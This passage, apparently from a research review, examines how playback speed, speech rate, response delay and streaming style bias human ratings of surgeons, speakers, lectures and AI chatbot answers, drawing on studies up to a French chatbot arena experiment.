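Perceived difficulty may not be enough to explain the effect of waiting either. Displaying a search of airline sites raised how much participants valued the service, though they presumably saw such a search as routine for a computer. We can't be sure they did, because Buell and Norton did not ask them how difficult they thought the search was.

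Efendić and colleagues tested difficulty more directly in two experiments with 100 people each. They called a prediction easy when nine or ten pieces of information were available and very difficult when there were only one or two. Participants judged slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they judged slow predictions as less accurate in one experiment and about as accurate in the other. Overall, slowness still improved judgments of human colleagues' predictions but had no significant effect on judgments of the algorithm's. Difficulty therefore matters for algorithms too, but it does not fully explain why people judge slow humans and slow algorithms differently.

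The results make the most sense if people first decide whether the time reflects work, and then whether more work would improve the result. A display mainly affects the first judgment, and difficulty mainly affects the second. None of these experiments varied both display and difficulty for the same machine, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

### What each account predicts for an instant answer

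Under the effort heuristic, people should rate an AI answer lower when it appears instantly than when the same answer appears after a delay, because less work seems to have gone into it. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses this heuristic to explain why people read a chatbot's delay as thoughtfulness. The prediction is weaker if people already assume that AI works quickly, a possibility that *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* raises for art. They would then infer little about a particular answer from its speed.

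The labour illusion predicts that readers will prefer a streamed answer to an instant one if they see streaming as work in progress. Chen and colleagues, who test these accounts with arena data, point out that streaming differs from the travel site's animation because it shows the answer itself. If the dating experiment's result carries over, a poor answer should do better when it appears at once. An answer that appears whole after 30 seconds of blank screen should do worse than either a streamed or an instant one, because readers wait without seeing any work.

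If people instead distrust slow machines, they should rate an instant answer at least as highly as a slower one. The instant answer's advantage should be largest over a noticeably slow answer and small over one that arrives at an ordinary speed, because in the sixth forecasting study fast predictions did no better than predictions of unknown speed.

If raters expect an AI to think longer about harder prompts, the effect of an instant reply should depend on the prompt. It should seem competent when the question is about a capital city and careless when it is a difficult legal question. These effects could cancel out on average. Suppose an instant answer competes against a streamed answer of equal quality and wins 60% of comparisons on easy prompts and 40% on difficult ones. With equal numbers of easy and difficult prompts, it wins half overall, even though delivery has distorted the votes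 on both. To detect this, researchers would need to group prompts by how difficult raters think they are for an AI, which may differ from how difficult they are for a person.

Those beliefs may also have changed since the forecasting studies. Chatbot providers now offer both "fast" and "thinking" modes, which could lead users to think that harder questions justify a longer wait, even from a machine.

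Raters might prefer streamed answers to instant ones for reasons other than apparent effort. Chen and colleagues note that text unfolding at a readable pace may be easier to follow, while readers may skim a block that appears all at once or take it for a stock reply. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell raters that an answer was written earlier and is only being replayed, then stream it. The advantage of streaming should shrink if raters reward the work they think they are watching, but remain if streaming simply helps them read.

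## Experiments with sped-up performances and speech

Raters score some performances higher when those performances are sped up. The clearest evidence comes from surgery, where researchers changed the playback speed of recordings and asked people to judge the surgeon's skill. Faster speech can also make a speaker seem more competent, but the effect shrinks or reverses when listeners struggle to keep up.

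### Surgical training videos

*The effect of video playback speed on surgeon technical skill perception* (Kelly, Petersen and colleagues, 2020) used ten recordings of peg transfer, a training exercise for laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery in which a person moves small objects between pegs with long instruments. Five recordings showed expert surgeons and five showed novice surgeons. All the raters were crowd raters, meaning paid online workers without training in the field they were judging.

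The researchers made nine versions of each recording, from 0.4 to 3.6 times real speed in steps of 0.4, and collected 40 ratings of each version. Raters scored depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency and tissue handling from 1 to 5 each, so totals ran from 4 to 20.

Each 0.4 step in speed raised experts' scores by 0.72 points on average and novices' scores by 0.24. At those rates, doubling the speed of a normal recording would add 1.8 points for an expert and 0.6 for a novice. Experts' scores kept rising past normal speed and levelled off at about 2.4 times real speed, so the effect was not just a penalty for slow motion.

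In a separate test, people watched one expert and one novice recording at various speeds. When asked, they could generally tell whether someone had altered the speed. Kelly (2020), in *Analysis and Control of Temporal Biases in Surgical Skill Evaluation*, had expected skill scores to fall once the speeding-up became obvious, but they did not. This suggests people don't discount speed just because they can see it is artificial. The evidence is indirect, though, because the question alerted people to possible editing, and nobody asked the raters who scored skill whether they had noticed any.

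Scores for efficiency rose with speed, as one might expect, but the average of the other three scores rose almost as much. Kelly and colleagues conclude that speed also biases ratings of qualities that have little to do with it. The rating form weakens this conclusion a little. Its descriptions of poor and middling depth perception include being "slow to correct" and "quick to correct", respectively, so raters had some reason to consider speed there too. The descriptions for tissue handling and use of both hands don't mention speed, but the researchers reported those scores only as part of an average that included depth perception.

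If raters form one overall impression and let it influence every score, asking separate questions won't prevent speed from affecting them all. A question about an AI answer's accuracy might then pick up the same bias as a question about its overall quality.

The researchers also used tracking data from the instruments to calculate measures such as smoothness of movement. When they adjusted these measures for each playback rate, none separated experts from novices better at higher speeds, so the wider gap in human scores seems to come from how people perceive fast movement. But there were only ten recordings, and the gap could also depend on the particular surgeons. The researchers had picked experts from the top fifth for experience, earlier scores and completion time, and novices from the bottom fifth, so the study can't show how playback rate affects ratings of someone who is slow but careful.

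### Real operations

In *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill*, Kelly, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 56 recordings of real robotic operations, including prostate removals and hysterectomies. Crowd raters watched the first minute of each recording at one of five speeds, again from 0.4 to 3.6 times real speed. They scored five aspects of skill, for a total of 5 to 25.

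The researchers compared 28 "expert" surgeons, whose recordings had earlier crowd scores in the top fifth, with 28 "proficient" surgeons from the bottom fifth. Even the bottom fifth were good, since most recordings in the full collection had scored between 20 and 22 out of 25. The recordings included no obvious novices because hospitals can't let them operate on patients.

The table shows the average rise in scores for each 0.8 increase in playback rate. The figures for the training exercise are twice those for a step of 0.4.

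| | Scale | Experts | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training exercise | 4 to 20 | 1.44 | 0.48 (novices) |
| Real operations | 5 to 25 | 0.16 | 0.27 (proficient surgeons) |

Speed raised scores in both studies, but its effect on experts was about nine times larger in the training exercise. The gap between the two groups widened with speed in the training exercise but narrowed in the real operations, where they scored almost the same at the highest speed.

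The narrowing of the gap between experts and proficient surgeons is the less certain result. The confidence intervals for the two increases overlap slightly, at 0.10 to 0.22 for experts and 0.19 to 0.35 for proficient surgeons. The labels also fitted the clips poorly, because they came from scores for recordings of about 15 minutes and raters saw only the first minute. When other raters scored that minute at normal speed, 11 of the 28 experts fell into the lower half and 11 of the 28 proficient surgeons into the upper half. If the labels had been unrelated to performance in that minute, about 14 of each group would have fallen into the wrong half, so the groups probably differed little to begin with.

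Speeding up a clip also shortens it, so one minute of surgery takes 150 seconds to watch at 0.4 times real speed and 17 seconds at 3.6 times. Kelly and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences between raters and for how long each spent on the evaluation. Speed still raised scores, but by much less than the difference between the group averages, and people who spent longer gave lower scores. Some of the apparent benefit of speed could therefore come from raters having less time to find fault.

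Evidence from edited recordings suggests that shorter viewing time doesn't fully explain the effect of speed on ratings. *Concordance between expert and nonexpert ratings* compared full and condensed recordings of trainee surgeons and found no reliable difference in ratings on any of four scales. Condensing a recording shortens it without making the surgeon's hands move faster. If brevity alone raised scores, the condensed versions should have scored higher, though the comparison could have missed small effects.

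### Which mistakes speed hides

Both surgical studies suggest that speed makes small mistakes harder to see. In the training exercise, the experts' few slips could go unnoticed at high speed and their movements could look smoother, while the novices' mistakes were obvious at any speed. In the real operations, everyone was competent, but the proficient surgeons presumably made more of the small errors that speed can hide, so they had more to gain from faster playback than the experts did.

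On this explanation, speed helps most when a performance contains many faults that are just large enough to notice at normal speed. It helps little when a performance is so clumsy that its faults stay visible, or when it has no faults to hide. This would explain the results of both studies, but the researchers arrived at the explanation after seeing those results and did not count the mistakes that raters noticed at each speed. They could test it by asking raters to mark each error as they watched.

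The gap in the real operations may also have closed partly because the experts' scores were already high and had less room to rise. Their scores levelled off at about twice real speed. Amplification, the idea that ease strengthens whatever reaction an item provokes, fits the first study's widening gap better than the second study's closing one.

Under both accounts of the results, speed does not raise the ratings of all performances equally. Kelly and colleagues propose speeding up recordings as a cheap way to tell experts from novices. The later results with real operations are a reason not to do this among competent surgeons, because higher speed made those groups look more alike.

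The experiments on exposure duration also don't explain the surgical results. In those experiments, people liked pictures less when they saw them for a shorter time, but sped-up surgeons score higher even though raters see them for less time. What the movement suggests about the surgeon probably influences raters more than any effect of the shorter viewing time.

### Fast talkers

Speech is closer to surgical video than to chat text, because listeners can't go back over what they've heard. In *Effects of Speech Rate on Personality Perception*, Smith, Brown and colleagues (1975) used a computer to speed up and slow down recordings of six speakers by up to 50%. Ratings of the speakers' competence rose steadily with speed, while ratings of their benevolence peaked at the normal rate. *An Association Between Speech Rate and Politeness* (2026) linked faster speech with less politeness in four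 studies of 369 people.

Later work suggests the benefit has a limit. For *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (2024), Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues played 332 Canadian students a recording about a plan to reduce tuition fees for students who worked part-time for their university. The speaker naturally talked at 174 words a minute, and the researchers changed her speed digitally without altering her pitch or intonation. Earlier experimenters had sometimes asked speakers to talk faster, which can also change their loudness and pitch.

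Some students heard strong arguments for the plan, such as smaller classes, and others heard weak ones, such as a prettier campus. The table shows how confident the speaker sounded, on a seven-point scale, and how strongly argument quality affected students' attitudes to the plan (partial eta squared).

| Words a minute | Speaker's confidence | Effect of argument quality |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 2.95 | 0.03 |
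| 148 | 4.70 | 0.15 |
| 192 | 5.89 | 0.10 |
| 197 | 5.39 | 0.06 |

The speaker sounded much more confident at 192 words a minute than at 113, but less confident at 197 than at 192. Five words a minute is too small a difference to convincingly explain that half-point drop. There is better evidence for the general pattern. When Guyer and colleagues combined six experiments with 3,958 people, rated confidence rose with speed at first, then levelled off or fell.

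Strong arguments did better than weak ones at every speed, but the gap was smaller when the speech was very slow or fast. The researchers think people considered the arguments less carefully at those speeds. In a second experiment, students felt less able to follow the message at 202 words a minute than at the speaker's natural pace, and this seemed to explain much of the change in how they responded to the arguments. The combined data showed the same pattern for argument quality, though the evidence was weaker than for confidence (p = 0.03).

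Fast speech can therefore make a speaker seem more confident while making listeners less sensitive to what the speaker says. When raters compare two spoken AI answers, playing both at the same fast speed could still distort the ranking, because both voices would sound confident and the better argument could lose some of its advantage.

The speed at which speech becomes too fast depends on the listener and the task. *Is Faster Better?* (Lang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites reviews that found comprehension starts to decline at nearly 250 words a minute. Listeners in the persuasion experiments felt strained at much lower speeds. In *Gender and speech rate in the perception of competence*, 45 listeners rated speakers as more competent when they spoke at a pace similar to the listeners' own than when they spoke slower or faster.

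A moderate pace also worked best in tests with voice assistants. Penn State's *Hey Siri* describes three experiments by Christenson, Ringler and Sirianni. In the first, 753 people used an assistant that recited a script to help them make a budget. They were more willing to use it when it spoke at a moderate pace than when it spoke slowly or fast. The second involved 266 people and a health plan. Those who heard a monologue at moderate speed were about 5.5 times as likely to share their contact details as those who heard it fast, and about twice as likely as those who heard it slowly. Letting people talk back and forth with the assistant reduced the disadvantages of slow and fast speech. These experiments measured willingness to use and trust an assistant, which could change even if its answers seemed no more or less correct.

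### Polished lectures

*Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2019) reports two experiments in which students watched either a fluent lecture, delivered smoothly and confidently, or a disfluent one. Students who saw the fluent lecture thought they had learned more and rated it more favourably, but they did no better on a test. Telling students beforehand that the instructor was experienced or inexperienced had no significant effect.

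Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2013 that fluent delivery affects how students evaluate instructors, and *Lecture Fluency Impacts Instructors’ Ratings of Other Instructors’ Teaching*, by Northern, Babineau and Tauber, extended the finding to ratings by other instructors. Students who saw the fluent lecture wrongly believed they had already learned more. But they were also more interested in the material and more willing to attend class, which could help them learn over a whole course, so better evaluations aren't necessarily mistaken.

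The lecture experiments show that delivery can change how useful people think an explanation was without changing what they learn from it. They are weak evidence about speed, because fluent lecturers also sound more confident and polished. Studies that changed lecture speed gave less reason to expect faster delivery to raise ratings. Times Higher Education describes research led by Sheri Robinson in which students rated a lecture's topic as less important when the lecturer spoke faster, and understood more when the lecturer spoke slowly. In *Instructor and student strategies to manage cognitive load*, a study of 209 people, students felt they learned more from videos at normal speed than from faster ones.

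People can feel that they learn less from a fast video without actually learning less. Lang and colleagues randomly assigned online learners to watch course videos at normal speed or 1.25 times normal speed, and the faster group tended to get better grades. That group also spent less time watching and attempted more of the course, so the benefit may have come from the time they saved. Together with the fluent-lecture experiments, this suggests that people's sense of how much they learned is a poor guide to whether the delivery helped or hurt their learning.

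Robinson's result also differs from the older findings on competence because the students judged the topic, not the speaker. Speaking quickly can make a person seem capable without making their message seem more valuable. Raters of AI answers are supposed to judge the message, so the findings on speakers' perceived competence may overstate how much speed would affect their ratings.

### When speed is evidence of quality

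A rater who gives a fast surgeon a higher score isn't being foolish. Skilled surgeons tend to finish faster, and completion time is one of the best objective predictors of technical skill. In ordinary footage, then, speed is real evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how much it should count:

odds of skill after seeing a fast performance = odds of skill before × P(fast | skilled) / P(fast | unskilled)

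Suppose that 80% of skilled surgeons and 20% of unskilled ones finish an exercise within two minutes. A rater who starts with even odds and sees someone finish within two minutes should move to odds of four to one, or an 80% chance that the surgeon is skilled. But if an experimenter sets the playback rate at random, fast versions are equally common for skilled and unskilled surgeons. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the added speed should not change the rater's belief. Raters in the surgical experiments mistakenly kept using speed, a normally reliable clue, after the researchers had made it uninformative.

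Raters could in principle ignore speed, because the way surgeons move also shows how skilled they are. Kelly trained a program that controlled for completion time and still told experts from novices with over 95% accuracy on the exercises most like real surgery.

A surgeon's pace is part of the performance that raters are judging and can reflect skill, so they have a reason to give credit for speed. They have no similar reason with a chat answer, because the same 300 words contain the same facts and mistakes whether they appear in three seconds or thirty. Server load and hardware can change the streaming rate without changing a word.

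Speed can still be a clue to where an answer came from, for instance if users have learned that slow models usually answer better. But speed is no guide to quality when an experimenter replays the same answer at different speeds, for the same reason as with the surgical videos.

The way speed hides mistakes in video also applies poorly to text. The researchers sped up their recordings by removing frames, so at 3.6 times real speed raters saw fewer than a third of the original images. Showing text faster removes none of it, so it could hide errors only by changing how people read, for example if a full screen encourages them to skim. Spoken answers are more like the videos.

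People treat speed as a sign of mastery in manual work, but in the forecasting experiments they trusted human colleagues more when those colleagues took their time. Writing an answer involves both practised skill and thought, so we can't tell from the surgical results alone whether raters would see a chatbot's speed as a sign of higher or lower quality.

A recording of a person typing, with pauses and corrections, would be a closer written equivalent of the surgical videos than a chatbot's stream is. Playing the recording faster would shorten the hesitations and make the writer look more assured, just as speeding up the videos makes a surgeon look smoother. A chatbot's stream usually contains no corrections, and its pauses often come from the server or the network, so speeding it up removes few signs of doubt that a rater could reasonably count against the answer.

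## Laboratory experiments on the pace of AI text

A few experiments have varied the pace of AI text. In the one that controlled wording most tightly, text that streamed a little faster than people could read was rated slightly higher than text that appeared almost at once. In another, people found answers more thoughtful after a wait of nine seconds than after two. But in most experiments where people judged the whole experience of using an AI system, faster responses got better ratings.

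### The same words at different streaming rates

Zhou and colleagues analysed ratings from 297 people who imagined they were writing with an AI tool. In each of ten scenarios, participants read the opening of a text, such as a story for young adults or an email from a tour company, and clicked a button to have the AI continue it. The researchers had prepared all the continuations in advance with GPT-4, so display speed could not affect the wording.

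The experiment used five display styles, paired with the texts at random. Three showed the letters in normal order, at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute. The other two ran at about 600 words a minute but showed the letters from last to first or in random order. Each participant saw every style twice, with different texts.

The continuation of one business email was about 70 words. It would take 27 seconds to appear at 160 words a minute, seven seconds at 600, and less than one second at 6,000. The fastest condition was therefore close to showing the text all at once, though the text was much shorter than many chatbot answers. The questions appeared only after the text was complete, and the form included an instruction to finish reading before responding.

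Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each text a display speed, so they predicted that quality ratings would not differ between speeds. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | 160 words a minute | 600 words a minute | 6,000 words a minute | Last letter first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the text | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Comfort of reading | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.31 |
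| Seems human | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The style of display had a small effect on quality ratings (partial eta squared 0.02) and a large one on comfort (0.19). Most of both effects came from the two scrambled styles, which nobody would use in a real chatbot. A calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, using only the three normal-order speeds, gives about 0.005 for quality and 0.013 for comfort, so speed accounted for roughly half a percent of the variation in quality ratings.

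Zhou and colleagues report that text shown in normal order scored higher for quality at 600 words a minute than at 160 or 6,000. The 0.14-point advantage over 6,000 is about 2.8 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance), which is just enough for statistical significance when comparing five groups. The 0.06-point advantage over 160 is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. These figures assume that every rating is independent, as the main analysis did. Comparing each person's ratings with one another might detect smaller differences.

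Quality ratings at 160 and 6,000 words a minute did not differ reliably, but text shown in normal order at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute was rated higher than text shown in the scrambled styles. For comfort, text at 600 words a minute scored more than 0.2 points higher than text at either 160 or 6,000. Text at 6,000 words a minute also seemed less human than text at the two lower speeds, though not reliably less trustworthy.

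Ratings for quality and comfort were both highest at 600 words a minute, as fluency theory would predict. But only three speeds were tested, so the true peak could be well above or below that. The lower score at 6,000 is harder to explain, because readers could take as long as they liked over text that had already appeared. Some participants found the sudden block of text overwhelming, which suggests that it made reading less comfortable even though it removed the wait.

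Comfort may not have caused the difference in quality ratings. The form asked about reading comfort immediately before quality, so participants had just been thinking about the display. This could have strengthened the link between the two ratings or helped people set their discomfort aside. Reversing the question order for half the participants would help show which.

Participants' comments support more than one explanation. Many read along as the text appeared and preferred the speed that suited their reading. One fast reader lost focus when the text was slow and had to reread it. Another participant said slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which made the answer seem accurate. This comment fits the effort heuristic better than fluency.

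Some participants also attributed qualities to the text that could only have come from the display or from chance. One thought the faster versions often lacked depth, and several found the randomly ordered version more creative, though they had seen different texts in that style. But participants had been asked to reflect on the differences between the five styles, which may have encouraged them to look for some.

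A readable pace may also help people understand text. Zhou and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which Tombaugh and colleagues showed text on a computer terminal at four speeds. People understood it better at about 300 words a minute than at about 150 or 9,600, while comprehension at 1,200 did not differ reliably from comprehension at 300. If pace also affects how well people understand chatbot answers, it could change how accurately and how generously they rate them.

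### A longer wait for the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues varied the delay before the chatbot's answer began instead of the speed at which the text appeared. The 240 participants, all adults in the United States who regularly used AI assistants, completed three short tasks with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants had to produce new material, such as a slogan, while others had to give advice, for example to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist.

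Participants saw a pulsing cursor for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on their group, before the first word of each answer appeared. The rest of the answer then streamed at 25 tokens a second, or about 1,150 words a minute at 1.3 tokens per word, so few people would have had to wait for more text once an answer had started. After the last task, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about the answers as a whole, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

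Thoughtfulness ratings averaged 5.76 in the 2-second group, significantly lower than the 6.09 in the 9-second group and the 6.11 in the 20-second group. Usefulness ratings averaged 6.19 in the 2-second group and 6.44 in the 9-second group, and the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either. Delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trustworthiness or how well the answers met expectations.

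The effect on thoughtfulness fits the effort heuristic, because thoughtfulness is the item that comes closest to measuring the work behind an answer. Increasing the wait from 9 to 20 seconds added almost nothing, so any benefit seems to come from a fairly short pause. The wait had no effect on trust, whereas people in the forecasting experiments trusted slow algorithms less. People may expect a chatbot to need time for writing and advice, even if they don't expect a forecasting program to need time for a prediction.

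Participants also interpreted the delay differently. About 27% of those who waited 2 seconds said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66% of those who waited 9 seconds and 82% of those who waited 20. Of the 140 participants who reported noticing one, 45% said it had made little or no difference, 31% took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Concerns about reliability were most common after the longest waits.

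In this experiment, GPT-4o wrote a new answer to whatever each participant typed, so participants did not all see the same answers. WSN (2026), New York University's student newspaper, incorrectly reported that the output was the same in every condition. Random assignment should balance most differences between the groups' answers, but not those caused by the delay itself. Twelve participants, seven of them in the 20-second group, said the wait had changed how they used the chatbot. One put as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid having to ask again.

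Fuller prompts could have led to better answers, so some of the increase in thoughtfulness may have been real. Participants sent similar numbers of prompts whatever the delay, which makes a large change in behaviour less likely, but the prompts may still have differed in detail. Tan and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people using AI image generators took longer waits as a sign that the system was "thinking harder" and sometimes rated the images higher even though the content was the same. Better prompts are therefore probably not the only explanation for effects of this kind.

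Another limitation is that each participant gave only one set of ratings, after receiving five or six answers on average, so the scores reflect a remembered impression of the whole session. They don't show whether delay affected how people judged the first answer, or whether the effect grew or faded as they got used to the delay. An annotator who rates each answer right after reading it might respond differently.

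Testing seven statements also made a false positive more likely. If delay had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one reaching the usual threshold of p = 0.05 would be 30%. A simple correction divides that threshold by seven, which gives 0.0071. The result for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) is right at that limit, and the result for usefulness (p = 0.028) is above it. This correction is stricter than necessary when the statements measure related things, as they probably do here, but the evidence for an effect on usefulness is still tentative.

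The researchers also removed 63 people because their typical delay was more than 20% above the target. This rule allowed 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the 2-second group but 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so an ordinary network problem was more likely to exclude someone from the fastest group. The people who remained in that group may have had better internet connections or differed in other ways. Because the exclusions came after random assignment, they weaken the guarantee that the groups were comparable at the start.

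### Pauses and the overall impression

In *QoNext*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from research on video and telephone networks, where engineers measure how delays and faults affect people's experience. They prepared four versions of the answer to each of 54 questions, varying whether it was accurate or inaccurate and concise or padded. More than 70 people rated the answers, producing 15,174 usable sets of ratings.

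The answers streamed at 10, 20 or 100 tokens a second (roughly 460, 920 or 4,600 English words a minute). Each also included one pause of 3, 5 or 7 seconds, either before the first word or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Participants gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for their overall impression, the quality of the content and the responsiveness of the system.

Accuracy had the largest effect on the overall impression, but speed and pauses also affected it. Scores were high at the fastest speed and dropped sharply at the slowest. Most people tolerated a three-second pause, but pauses of five and seven seconds clearly lowered satisfaction. The length of the pause mattered more than its position. Every answer contained a pause, so the experiment cannot show whether three seconds is worse than no pause at all.

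The drop at the slowest speed is surprising because 460 words a minute is still well above average reading speed, and Zhou and colleagues' participants gave their highest ratings at a similar pace. One possible reason for the drop is that Guo and colleagues' participants rated 54 answers in a session and may have skimmed many of them faster than the text appeared. They may also have counted speed as a benefit in itself because they were asked for an overall score.

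The separate scores help test this second possibility. When Guo and colleagues averaged the ratings for each combination of content and delivery, overall impression correlated at 0.93 with content quality and 0.47 with responsiveness. The weakest correlation was between content quality and responsiveness, so people could dislike how an answer arrived and still recognise that it was good.

The figure of 0.93 probably overstates how much content would matter in ordinary comparisons. Half the answers were deliberately inaccurate, sometimes absurdly so. One said that the way to make a conversation interesting is for one person to talk for two hours while everyone else nods. Such large differences in content dominate the overall score. Two good answers from leading models would differ much less, so delivery could influence the result more.

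The correlations also suggest that raters did not judge content and delivery completely separately. Given how strongly content quality and responsiveness each correlate with the overall score, the correlation between them must be at least about 0.11. Guo and colleagues set delivery and content separately, so if the combinations were balanced, the two ratings should correlate only if one judgment affected the other. Smooth delivery may have made the content seem better, or good content may have made the system seem more responsive, but the correlation alone doesn't show which.

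Guo and colleagues also provide evidence on whether easy delivery amplifies reactions to good and bad answers. They trained a program to predict people's ratings and included a term that let the effect of speed depend on the content. Removing that term reduced the correlation between predicted and actual overall scores only from 0.912 to 0.903. Content and speed therefore seem to have affected the overall impression mostly independently, although this test is indirect.

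### Silence from a voice agent

People respond more strongly to delays in conversation, where a silence can seem awkward or suggest that something has gone wrong. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) studied this in virtual reality. Their 54 participants each spoke to nine AI characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum. The characters took about 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to reply. During the wait they either did nothing, displayed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

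Without any of these signals, participants rated characters that replied after 6.5 seconds worse than those that replied after 1.5 seconds on all six questions, including how competent the character was and whether they would talk to it again. The differences between 1.5 and 4 seconds were significant only on the question about how quickly the character had replied. At the end, 31 of the 54 participants chose a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds as their least favourite.

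The thinking gestures made the two longer delays seem shorter but did not reliably improve ratings of competence or general impression. Appearing to think was therefore not enough to produce the benefit found in labour-illusion experiments. Unlike the travel website's list of airlines, a gesture and a "hmm" don't show what work the system is doing.

Maslych and colleagues asked about the characters, not about whether their replies were correct. Even the competence question was about whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", and a slow speaker can reasonably score lower on interactivity. The results may also have little bearing on chat text. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users of text chatbots preferred a short delay to both a long one and an instant reply because it seemed more realistic.

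### Word by word or line by line

Jin and Gong (2026) compared AI answers that appeared word by word with answers that appeared line by line. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people accepted the word-by-word answers more readily because they felt more immersed, but the advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content.

This result supports the idea that watching text unfold can make people more receptive, but people can accept an answer without judging it to be good. The advantage was smaller for people who needed to understand the text. Raters also have to understand an answer to judge it properly, so they may benefit less from immersion than casual readers do.

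The comparison does not isolate speed either. Two answers can take the same time to finish even if one appears word by word and the other line by line. Zhou and colleagues displayed text letter by letter, while most chatbots display one or more tokens at a time, so the size of the pieces could also affect how well the results apply to real products.

### Judging the text or judging the service

The results seem to conflict less once they are grouped by what people were judging.

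| Experiment | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Quality of the text | Slightly higher at 600 words a minute than at 6,000 |
| Tan and colleagues | Thoughtfulness of the answers | Higher after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2 |
| Guo and colleagues | Overall impression | Higher with fast streaming and short pauses |
| Maslych and colleagues | Competence of a voice agent | Higher after 1.5 seconds than after 6.5 |

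People favored the fastest delivery when they judged a service or a character, but not when they judged text. This may be because a pause could make an answer seem more carefully considered while making the system less pleasant to use. Suppose a wait raises the impression of the text by 0.3 points and lowers the impression of the service by 0.5. A rater who gives the text two thirds of the weight would score the slower answer 0.03 points higher overall, while a rater who weights the two equally would score it 0.1 points lower.

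Delivery also affected ratings more when the question was more directly about delivery. Zhou and colleagues found that speed affected comfort more than quality. In the voice experiment, delay had a partial eta squared of 0.42 for how quickly the agent seemed to reply and 0.07 for competence. These comparisons within experiments are better evidence than comparisons between studies, because the same people answered both questions about the same material.

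The type of question cannot fully explain the results, though. Zhou and colleagues also asked whether people liked the tool and would use it, and neither rating differed reliably between the three normal-order speeds. Tan and colleagues' participants reported little frustration during the tasks, even in the 20-second group. If people always rated the experience better when answers came faster, both experiments should have found some sign of it.

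The studies also differ in how easily people could compare speeds. Tan and colleagues' participants each experienced only one delay, so they had to judge it against their usual experience of chatbots. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Maslych and colleagues, everyone experienced several delays and could notice when one was unusually long. Most of the pauses in Guo and colleagues' experiment also came partway through an answer, which may feel more like a fault than waiting for the first word does.

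Researchers could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same answers with the same delays, then randomly assigning each person to judge either the text or the service. Zhou, Tan, Guo, Maslych and their respective colleagues each asked all their participants the same questions. Ratings on one question could therefore have influenced ratings on the next, and asking about speed or comfort could have drawn people's attention to it.

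The distinction matters for AI evaluation because raters asked to pick the better answer are not told whether speed should count. Those who take "better" to mean more accurate and those who take it to mean more pleasant to use could respond to the same delay in opposite ways.

### How large the effects would be in a comparison

None of these four experiments asked people to choose between two answers, but their results allow a rough estimate of how such choices would turn out. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of 600 and 6,000 words a minute, the average ratings differed by about 0.17 standard deviations. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the average thoughtfulness ratings for 9 and 2 seconds differed by about 0.31 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from the favoured condition would be higher than one from the other condition about 55% of the time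 in the first case and 59% in the second.

In the Bradley–Terry model, those win rates correspond to quality leads of about 0.2 and 0.35. Leads this size could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models if one always had the favoured delivery, but would rarely make a poor answer beat a good one.

The effect could be larger than this estimate when one person compares two answers directly. The estimate counts differences between people as noise, including that some give higher scores than others, and a direct comparison removes this noise. Seeing a fast answer beside a slow one could also draw attention to the delivery. Chen and colleagues found a much larger penalty for answers shown all at once in the French arena, where voters saw two answers side by side.

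## Blind votes on the same AI answer, streamed or shown at once

Voters in a French chatbot arena were about half as likely to choose an answer when it appeared all at once as when the same words streamed onto the screen. Chen and colleagues found this in the records of the public website, which randomly chose how to deliver some of its answers for two months in 2026. They also found that slow answers caused by busy servers had no detectable effect on votes but made people less likely to ask another question.

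### The arena and its designers' expectation

The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run the arena, compar:IA, as a free public service. It opened in October 2024, and by February 2026 it had received more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes, according to Termignon and colleagues, who built it. Visitors need no account and receive no payment. On the home page, they can read that their votes go into a free dataset for refining future models. They can choose one answer or call the two equal, and can add labels such as "complete" or "superficial". They can also give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

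Schools and universities use the site heavily. PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has built it into a course on AI, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through that course in 2026. Many visitors typed identical prompts, probably because of class exercises, and these repeated prompts made the experiment possible.

Termignon and colleagues list response time among the things that might bias votes. They write that faster answers "may be perceived as more fluent or reliable" and that slower ones may lose support regardless of their content, but they did not test this. They were also referring to the time models take to generate an answer, whereas the random draw compared streaming with all-at-once display. The study of busy servers therefore tests their expectation more directly.

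### A cache that replayed answers too fast

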